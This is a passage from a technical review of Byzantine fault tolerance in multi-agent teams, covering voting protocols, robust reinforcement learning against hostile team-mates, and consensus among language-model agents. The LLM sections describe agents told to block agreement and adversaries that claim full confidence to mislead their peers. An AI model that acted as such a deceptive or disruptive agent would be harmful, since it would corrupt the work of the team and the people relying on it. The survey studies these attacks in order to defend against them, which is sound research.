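A single round of voting is not enough to ensure that agents act together. Suppose there are five honest agents and one attacker, and the task requires three agents to act together. Each willing agent votes yes and acts if it counts at least four yes votes. If exactly three honest agents are willing, the attacker can vote yes to one of them and no to the other two. The first then counts four yes votes and acts alone. With a threshold of five, the same attack works when exactly four honest agents are willing.

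Mao and colleagues instead use several rounds of voting. A shared random source sets the number of rounds, and nobody, including the attackers, can tell which round is the last until it arrives. In each round before the last, a willing agent stays in only if it counts at least $q + b$ yes votes, where $b$ is the number of attackers. Otherwise it drops out and cannot return. In the last round, each remaining agent acts if it counts at least $q$ yes votes.

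In the example, an agent needs four votes in an ordinary round and three in the last. If four or five honest agents are willing, they all stay in and act. If three are willing, the attacker can make one drop out. If the next round is the last, the other two can each reach three votes with the attacker's help and act without the third. If it is an ordinary round, they fall short of four votes, so both drop out and nobody acts.

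The attacker therefore gets one attempt and has to guess which round will be the last. The probability of failure is at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds, which is 10% if ten numbers are equally likely. Mao and colleagues used at most five rounds in their experiments, so the theorem alone could not guarantee a failure probability below 20%.

The protocol can tolerate more attackers than full agreement can. It needs $q + b$ willing honest agents to be sure of acting, so it needs $q + 2b$ agents in total. With $q = 2$, eight agents can tolerate three attackers, while the original generals problem requires ten. The attackers' share can approach one half if $q is small compared with $b$. This is consistent with the one-third bound because honest agents may disagree as long as enough of them act, and the protocol may occasionally fail.

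The following table shows the team's performance under a trained attacker as a percentage of its performance without one. For the last column, Mao and colleagues repeatedly trained the team and the attacker against each other, as in Xue and colleagues' method, but left out the message filter, so the column doesn't test the full method.

| Task | Honest agents / needed / attackers | Voting protocol | AME | ADMAC | Repeated training |
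|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, small team | 4 / 2 / 1 | 96.1 | 62.4 | 25.6 | 0 |
| Hunting, large team | 20 / 4 / 2 | 100 | 100 | 54.1 | 16.5 |
| Arriving together | 3 / 2 / 1 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0 |
| StarCraft, Banelings | 4 / 3 / 1 | 98.4 | 92.9 | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| StarCraft, Zealots | 3 / 2 / 1 | 51.5 | training failed | training failed | 6.2 |

Mao and colleagues suspect that AME lost performance when several actions had similar support, a split vote that Sun and colleagues' extra condition excludes. They attribute ADMAC's results to its training on particular kinds of attack.

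The protocol's caution is a disadvantage in the Zealot battle. It is sure to act only if all three Zealots are willing, and the enemy can shoot them while they wait. The comparison also favours the protocol, because every task requires agents to act together on a specific target. Mao and colleagues note that the protocol does not work in environments without such a target.

### Spreading communication across the team

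A team is easier to disrupt if it depends on a few channels. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that in T2MAC, a learned communication method, 30% of the channels between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. Their remedy, DMAC, trains an adversary to close channels. Its reward is higher when the team does worse and when it closes fewer channels, so it learns to find the important ones. The team then trains against this adversary and learns to use other channels.

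The table gives T2MAC teams' success rates in per cent, under no attack and under an attacker trained to lower the team's reward.

| Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, AME | Attack, Xue and colleagues' method | Attack, DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 81.2 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 60.4 |
| Navigation | 87.4 | 30.1 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 62.7 |
| Road junctions | 91.7 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 47.4 | 70.4 |
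| Hunting | 88.6 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 66.3 |

DMAC also slightly raised the success rate when there was no attack, to 83.7% in StarCraft. But it has no formal guarantee, and attacks still lowered these teams' success rates by at least 20 percentage points. Its training adversary only blocks messages, whereas a real attacker can replace them with false ones. Several routes also help less when only one agent knows the relevant fact.

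Some messages matter more than others, even in a team with many channels. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, altering the messages the receiver was most sensitive to did at least as much harm as altering random ones in almost all tests. Teams that shared their full observations were easier to disrupt than teams with a learned protocol of short messages.

### Language models that have to agree

Teams of language models also rely on messages, but these are in ordinary text, and the models have usually not trained together. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether such teams could agree on a number. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the honest agents all had to settle on one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A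 run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Over 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agreed more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Mentioning in the instructions that Byzantine agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

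Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one made the rate of valid agreement collapse. Mostly the honest agents ran out of time, which was one of the outcomes the Byzantine agents were instructed to cause. They rarely settled on a bad number.

Without Byzantine agents, ordinary programs could reach valid agreement in one round by following a simple rule such as "adopt the lowest first proposal". The failures therefore reflect how these models behave when they have to improvise a procedure. Both models are small and date from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

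### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported much better results with six of seven agents (85.7%) faulty. In their method, CP-WBFT, every agent answers a question and receives a confidence score. Agents adopt answers from neighbours with higher scores than their own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

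The score can be the agent's own stated confidence, or it can come from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is correct. With the probe and a fully connected network, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3%, or one in seven, to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. With stated confidence, the share rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics questions but only from 25.7% to 30% on safety questions.

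However, the "Byzantine" agents in these experiments were weaker models trying to answer correctly. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for the faulty agents and GPT-4o-mini for the honest one, or an older and a newer Llama model, respectively. They tested each task on ten questions, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong.

Even so, the faulty agents were often right. In mathematics, 70% of all first answers were correct, so the six faulty agents must have answered at least 65% of the questions correctly on average, even if the honest agent made no mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a group can find its most competent member, but it doesn't test resistance to an attacker.

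### Letting the receiver judge

An attacker can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, make this objection to CP-WBFT and propose that receivers score the answers themselves. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent repeats four steps:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own language model to score every answer it receives, and its own, from 0 to 1.
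3. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest.

For example, suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. It drops only the answer scored 0.2 if $F = 1$, and the answers scored 0.3 and 0.2 if $F = 3$.

Agents discard only the lowest-scoring answers, so the network needs to be only $(F+1)$-robust. Figura and colleagues' method trims at both ends and requires $(2H+1)$-robustness for $H$ Byzantine agents. If at most $F$ of a reliable agent's neighbours are Byzantine, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee about scores is of little use if the model judges answers badly. An overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake.

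Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven agents. The adversaries sent answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the four strongest agents before and after they communicated over a fully connected network.

| Questions | Strong model | Adversaries | CP-WBFT with stated confidence | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
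| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT 2025, mathematics | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

The first three tests also included two weaker honest agents. On the MATH problems, SAC raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 26% to 34%. Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of adversary, which did not adapt its answers to the receivers' scoring. An attacker that writes convincing false solutions might do more damage.

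### Agreement and correctness

These three studies use the word "Byzantine" for different things and measure success differently.

| | Task | Byzantine agents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Choose any one of the honest agents' starting numbers | Models told to prevent agreement | All honest agents hold the same valid number |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answer selected questions | Weaker models doing their best | Correct answers |
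| Lee and colleagues | Answer questions | Weaker models doing their best, and adversaries that claim full confidence | Correct answers |

In the number game, no starting number is better than another, so an agent cannot work out by reasoning which one the group should choose. It has to coordinate with the others, and one disruptive member can keep everyone undecided. Agreement matters much less in a mathematics problem, because there is a right answer that an agent can work out or check for itself.

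The one-third bound limits what any procedure can guarantee when traitors can send different agents different messages. Berdoz and colleagues' Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so the argument for the bound does not apply to them. Their groups also failed without any Byzantine agents, because having few enough traitors helps only if the honest agents follow a procedure that works. The bound therefore does not determine which result to expect.

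For questions with checkable answers, even an honest majority is unnecessary. An agent that can solve the problem alone can ignore every message, so Byzantine agents cannot change its answer, however many there are. In the HMMT test, the four strong agents had every answer right before they communicated, and listening to the others lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points, even with SAC.

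## When the actions themselves are Byzantine: Li et al. 2024 and later work

An agent that sends honest messages can still ruin a team's work through its actions. Li and colleagues (preprint 2023, ICLR 2024) studied teams in which a fault or an attack may cause one agent to take arbitrary actions. They cite Yin and colleagues and Xue and colleagues for the term "Byzantine failure", which they explain as a situation in which the defenders know neither which ally is compromised nor what it will do.

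In both cited papers, the defenders do not know who is faulty. Yin and colleagues let a faulty worker send anything. Xue and colleagues study a trained team with a hostile member, but that member corrupts only its messages. Li and colleagues let the faulty agent take arbitrary actions, which no median or message filter can intercept.

### Preparing for every ally to be hostile

M3DDPG (2019) trains each agent as if all its team-mates would shift their actions in the most harmful direction, within a small limit. Phan and colleagues (2020, 2021) treated every agent as a potential adversary and trained the team against such adversaries. Li and colleagues argue that such training can make agents too cautious, because an attacker is unlikely to control every agent.

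Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a heavy crate with a partner or carry small boxes alone. The crate earns 10 if the partner cooperates and −10 if the partner is hostile and drops it. The small boxes earn 4 either way. A robot that assumes its partner is hostile always works alone and earns 4. But if only a quarter of partners are hostile, always carrying the crate would earn 5 on average.

Training separately against every possible group of hostile agents means covering many cases, 1,023 for a team of ten. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that such methods often explore each case too little, so the attackers they train against are weaker than the worst ones the team could meet.

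### A hidden type for every agent

In a *Bayesian game*, some facts about the players are hidden, and each player acts on its beliefs about those facts. Li and colleagues treat trustworthiness as one of these facts. At the start of an episode, chance (called "nature" in game theory) gives each agent a *type*, which is 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. If an agent is adversarial, the attacker's policy chooses its actions. The attacker knows all the types and tries to minimise the team's reward. Cooperative agents have to infer the other agents' types from what they observe.

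The robot in the example begins with a probability of 0.25 that its partner is hostile. Before choosing a job, it sees the partner leave its post. Suppose an adversarial partner does this with probability 0.6 and a cooperative one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is adversarial is now

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.6}{0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = 0.67.$$

Sharing the crate would now earn −3.3 on average, so the robot works alone. If the partner had stayed at its post, the probability would have fallen to 0.13, and sharing would have earned 7.4 on average. The table compares four ways of deciding.

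| How the robot decides | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the partner is hostile | 4 |
| Uses the initial probability of 0.25 | 5 |
| Updates its belief after seeing one action | 6.65 |
| Knows the partner's type | 8.5 |

Planning on the initial probabilities is called *ex ante*, and planning on the current belief is called *ex interim*. Let $\theta$ stand for the types of all the agents, $H$ for what an agent has seen and done so far, and $V_\theta$ for the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$. With $\pi$ for the team's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the attacker's, the two aims are

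$$\text{ex ante: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\right], \qquad \text{ex interim: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\right].$$

The only difference is the probability used to weight the types. Li and colleagues interpret M3DDPG and the work of Phan and colleagues as ex ante methods. M3DDPG corresponds to the extreme assumption that every agent has type 1.

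The contrast is greatest for an agent that keeps using the initial probabilities even after seeing suspicious behaviour. An agent with memory, trained to maximise its average return over whole episodes, could learn to react to such behaviour without calculating an explicit belief.

### Existence and dominance

Li and colleagues proved that both an ex ante and an ex interim equilibrium exist if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, the set of types is compact, and policies do not change over time.

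The equilibrium may require agents to act at random. Suppose two agents each press one of two buttons, and the team earns a point when their choices match, but one agent is hostile. If the honest agent always presses the left button, the attacker learns to press the right one and the team earns nothing. If the honest agent chooses at random, the team earns half a point on average, whatever the attacker does.

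The second result is that the ex interim policy *weakly dominates* the ex ante policy as time goes to infinity, meaning that it earns at least as much against the worst attacker for any true assignment of types. The proof requires a finite number of possible assignments, each with a positive initial probability. According to the proof, Bayes' rule then makes the belief converge to the truth, and no policy can do better than one that is optimal for the true types.

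However, beliefs converge to the truth only if the types behave differently. If a hostile partner copies a cooperative one exactly, every action is equally likely under both types, so the robot's belief stays at 0.25 however long it watches. The copying itself does no harm, but the attacker can wait and attack when it will do the most damage. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it does not guarantee an advantage in a short episode.

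### Learning at two speeds

Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. It trains the team and the attacker together:

1. At the start of each episode, it draws the types at random. With probability 0.5 there is no adversary, and otherwise each agent is equally likely to be the adversary. In a team of four, each agent therefore has a 12.5% chance.
2. A recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier observations, estimates each agent's beliefs about the others. Exact Bayesian updating would require the other agents' policies, which an agent cannot access after deployment. During training the true types are known, so the network can learn to predict them.
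3. Each agent chooses an action using its observations and its belief. If an agent is adversarial, the attacker's action replaces its own.
4. The algorithm updates the team's policy to raise the expected return and the attacker's policy to lower it.

The attacker learns faster than the team, so in theory it stays close to the best possible attack on the team's current policy. Li and colleagues proved that this process converges to the ex interim equilibrium with probability 1, but under strong assumptions. Training must visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often, and a globally stable equilibrium must exist. The stability assumption already excludes the endless cycling that makes such games hard to solve.

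In practice, large learning rates made the attacker unstable in the matrix game. Li and colleagues instead made the attacker learn faster than the team by updating it every training round and the team only every fifth or tenth round.

### Tests on three tasks

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in three environments:

- **A matrix game.** Two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they earn a reward for choosing the same action, and in the other for choosing different actions.
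- **Level-Based Foraging.** Four agents on a 12-by-12 grid collect food, and some of it requires several agents to work together.
- **StarCraft II, "4m vs 3m".** Four soldiers fight three enemies. One of the four is the adversary, so three honest soldiers face three enemies.

For each of five random seeds, they attacked every agent in turn, for a total of 20 attacks on a team of four. The team's policies stayed fixed while each attacker trained against them.

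Against these attackers, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack on all three tasks. It did about as well as a version that was given the true types, and it matched ordinary MAPPO when there was no attack.

The StarCraft battles show how the other methods failed. In one battle, an adversary lured two M3DDPG soldiers away from the fight, leaving the third alone against three enemies. Soldiers trained with an ex ante version of MAPPO sometimes retreated at the right moment, but split their fire between two enemies. The EIR-MAPPO soldiers concentrated their fire, and healthy soldiers moved forward to shield wounded ones.

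Li and colleagues also tested agents that acted at random, noise in one agent's observations, and attackers trained against a different algorithm. Across all attacks, EIR-MAPPO's average reward exceeded the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in Level-Based Foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. These averages mix the strongest attackers with much milder disturbances, so they do not measure the advantage in the worst case.

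The comparison with the ex ante version may be flawed. According to the published settings, the policy networks had no memory of their own but EIR-MAPPO's belief network did, so some of its advantage may come from remembering the past rather than from forming explicit beliefs about who is hostile. M3DDPG was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for continuous actions, and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to tasks with a few discrete ones.

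The adversary's actions were also limited. In Level-Based Foraging, Li and colleagues turned off collisions so the adversary could not block its team-mates, and in StarCraft it could not shoot them. A hostile robot in a real warehouse could block other robots and attack them.

The biggest limitation is the assumption of at most one adversary, which stays the same for the whole episode. The definitions extend easily to several adversaries, and Li and colleagues call the extension straightforward, but training is harder to extend. In a team of ten, there are ten ways to choose one adversary and 385 ways to choose between one and four.

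### Relying less on other agents

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* avoids this growth by training without any attackers. Its method, MIR3, subtracts a penalty from the reward,

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t),$$

where $I(h_t; a_t)$ is the *mutual information* between the agents' histories and their actions, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The penalty encourages agents to depend less on what they have observed, including their team-mates' behaviour, so a faulty team-mate has less influence on them. Under certain conditions, maximising this adjusted reward raises a lower bound on performance under attack.

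MIR3 teaches agents to react less to their team-mates, whereas EIR-MAPPO teaches them to watch their team-mates closely. If $\lambda$ is too large, MIR3 agents will also ignore useful information, but a well-chosen $\lambda$ did not reduce normal performance in the StarCraft tests. In tests with real robots, MIR3 did 14.29% better than the best competing method.

### Attacking the agents that help

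Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the restriction to one victim. They observed that a team trained against attacks on single agents learns to help the victim, and they designed an attack that targets the helpers:

1. The attacker picks an agent at random and makes it take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team.
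2. It calculates which other agents would change their behaviour most in response.
3. For the next three steps, it makes those agents take harmful actions too.

A neural network predicts how much damage the attack would do at different moments, so the attacker can choose a good time to start. Each attack lasts four steps, so two attacks alter actions in at most eight steps of a battle.

The defence, WALL, trains the team against this attack. The table gives win rates (%) averaged over six StarCraft battles, with five seeds each. All teams use QMIX, a standard method for cooperative agents. The "evolved" attacks combine several trained attackers, each targeting one agent at a time. ROMANCE, an earlier defence, trains against these evolved attacks.

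| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attacks | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The last column favours WALL because WALL was trained against the same kind of attack. The result for evolved attacks is stronger evidence, since WALL outperformed ROMANCE, which had been trained against them.

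The damage also varied greatly between battles. The Wolfpack attack cut plain QMIX's win rate to about 10% in a battle where one unit heals the others, but only to 84% in a battle with three units on each side. The attack did less damage when Lee, Hwang and colleagues chose the follow-up victims by distance from the first one, so the agents that matter most to a victim are not always the nearest.

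### Faults that move between agents

Real faults may be temporary. A robot's controller can fail for a few seconds and recover, and then a different robot can fail. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train teams to handle such faults with a method called MARTA. It adds two learning components, used only during training. At each step, the Switcher chooses which agent fails, if any, and the Adversary chooses that agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm.

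The Switcher loses $c$ from its reward each time it causes a fault. If $c = 2$, it causes a fault that would reduce the team's expected return by 5 but not one that would reduce it by 1. If $c = 0$, it can gain by causing faults all the time, and the team learns to be overcautious, as with the older worst-case methods. A higher $c$ therefore concentrates training on the moments when a fault does the most damage. In a traffic task, the Switcher intervened mostly at junctions and where cars enter or leave. The Switcher can also work with a fixed limit on the number of faults instead of a penalty.

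Mguni and colleagues proved that the resulting game has a unique value and that a form of Q-learning converges to the game's solution. The proof covers tables of values and linear models, but not the neural networks used in the experiments.

Under faults, MARTA raised QMIX's final return by 11.1% in the traffic task, 21.4% in a pursuit task and 44.6% in Level-Based Foraging. In StarCraft, it raised the return by 114.9% with three soldiers and by 9.3% with eight. A smaller team has fewer members to cover for a faulty one, which may explain part of this difference. The results come from only three seeds, and each figure uses the best policy saved during training.

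MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed about equally when the same agent was faulty throughout and the test faults resembled those in training. When any agent could fail at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments. This fits the assumptions behind EIR-MAPPO, because a correct belief about which agent just failed is of little use if another agent fails next. But these faults also differed from those in training, so the test does not show how much of the gap arose because the faulty agent changed and how much because the faults were unfamiliar.

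### Separating the team into two groups

The attacks above mostly choose actions that lower the team's estimated reward. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead attack the links between agents. At the start of each training episode, their method, IBAL, divides the team into two random groups and does two things to reduce the influence of each on the other:

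- It sets to zero the parts of each agent's observations that reveal most about the other group.
- With some probability, it replaces the smaller group's actions with those least related to what the larger group is doing.

The probability of replacing actions rises as the team improves. Mutual information measures the influence in both cases. In StarCraft, the hidden parts turned out to be those showing the other group's units, so the agents had to fight without seeing some of their own side.

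In a battle that included a medical unit, the attack drove that unit away from the soldiers. Teams trained with IBAL learned to send wounded soldiers to follow the unit and bring them back once healed. Teams with ordinary training rarely did this.

IBAL also held up better than the other methods when one or two units were disabled from the start. With one unit disabled, it won 88.4% of battles with eight soldiers and 88.7% of battles with a medical unit. Replacing the hidden observations with random noise lowered these win rates to 78.1% and 71.9%, probably because noisy observations still contain some information. But a disabled unit is easier to handle than a Byzantine one because it does not actively mislead or obstruct the others.

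WALL often performed well against the Wolfpack attack but much worse against the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL performed best against every attack in this comparison, but an attack designed against IBAL might do more damage.

### Does robustness carry over?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments to see what makes teams robust. The experiments covered three common algorithms, 18 tasks (including robotic hands, groups of quadcopters, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids) and 13 kinds of disturbance affecting observations, actions or the environment.

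They distinguish *robustness*, how well the team performs while a disturbance continues, from *resilience*, how well it recovers afterwards. They measure resilience by starting the team in a disturbed state and then letting it act without disturbing it further. A team can have one property without the other. For example, robots may recover well after a collision but fail whenever their sensors are slightly noisy.

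Robustness to one kind of disturbance often did not extend to another. Policies that tolerated altered actions in all agents could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. In the earlier EIR-MAPPO paper, which has the same first author, training against hostile actions also protected the team against noisy observations. The paper's explanation was that noise ultimately does harm by changing actions. The larger study suggests that this protection does not hold in general.

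Ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, had more effect than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. Better settings improved normal performance by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings also raised the robustness of methods designed to be robust by 65.83%.

Gains of this size make small differences between methods hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used the same settings for EIR-MAPPO and its competitors, which is fair in one sense, but those settings may have suited some methods better than others. An advantage of about 6% could disappear if each method were tuned separately.

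The study's attacks on actions were milder than those in the EIR-MAPPO tests. The harmful policy determined only 20% of an affected agent's behaviour, or 10% if all agents were affected. The results are therefore more informative about partial faults than about an agent that an attacker fully controls.

### Learning while under attack

All these methods prepare a team in advance by simulating faults or by limiting how strongly agents react. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study what a team can learn from experience when the attacker is already present. A central planner chooses an action for every agent. An unknown, fixed group of agents sees the plan and may replace its own actions. The planner observes the reward and the new state, but not what the compromised agents did. Unlike Li and colleagues, Sun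 and Wang do not assume prior probabilities for which agents are hostile.

The planner's goal is to find a policy with a high *security value*, the return it guarantees against the worst possible attack. But its experience shows only how well its policies did against the attack that took place, which may have been much weaker than the worst one.

For example, a planner sends two robots through either the north or the south corridor, and knows that the second robot is compromised. That robot can sabotage trips through only one of the corridors, but the planner doesn't know which. If the robot never sabotages anything, every trip succeeds and the planner cannot find out which corridor is safe. Whatever the planner does, in at least one of the two possible cases it will choose the unsafe corridor at least half the time on average.

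Sun and Wang used an argument of this kind to prove that no algorithm can guarantee security from such observations alone. Their *security regret* is the sum, over $K$ episodes, of the difference between the best possible security value and the security value of the policy in use. It equals the ordinary regret, which compares the best security value with the team's actual expected return, plus a *response gap* $D_K$. This gap measures how much weaker the actual attacks were than the worst ones. In the corridor example, the ordinary regret is zero, but the security regret can grow in proportion to the number of trips.

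Their own algorithm has an expected security regret of at most order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

ignoring logarithms, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. If the attacker always does its worst, the gap is zero, and four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average loss per episode. A restrained attacker is harder to learn from because it hides what it could do. The algorithm achieves this without ever identifying the compromised agents.

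The bound is mainly of theoretical interest for now. Four agents with five actions each already have 625 joint actions. Sun and Wang also assume that the planner can solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, but do not show that a computer can solve it efficiently.

They also found that whether acting at random helps depends on what the attacker sees. In the two-button game, a random choice earned half a point on average because the attacker had to choose without knowing it. If the attacker sees the honest agent's choice first, it can always press the other button, so randomness no longer helps. Sun and Wang proved that there is always a best policy that uses no randomness if the attacker sees the plan, but that the planner may need to randomise if the attacker doesn't see it.
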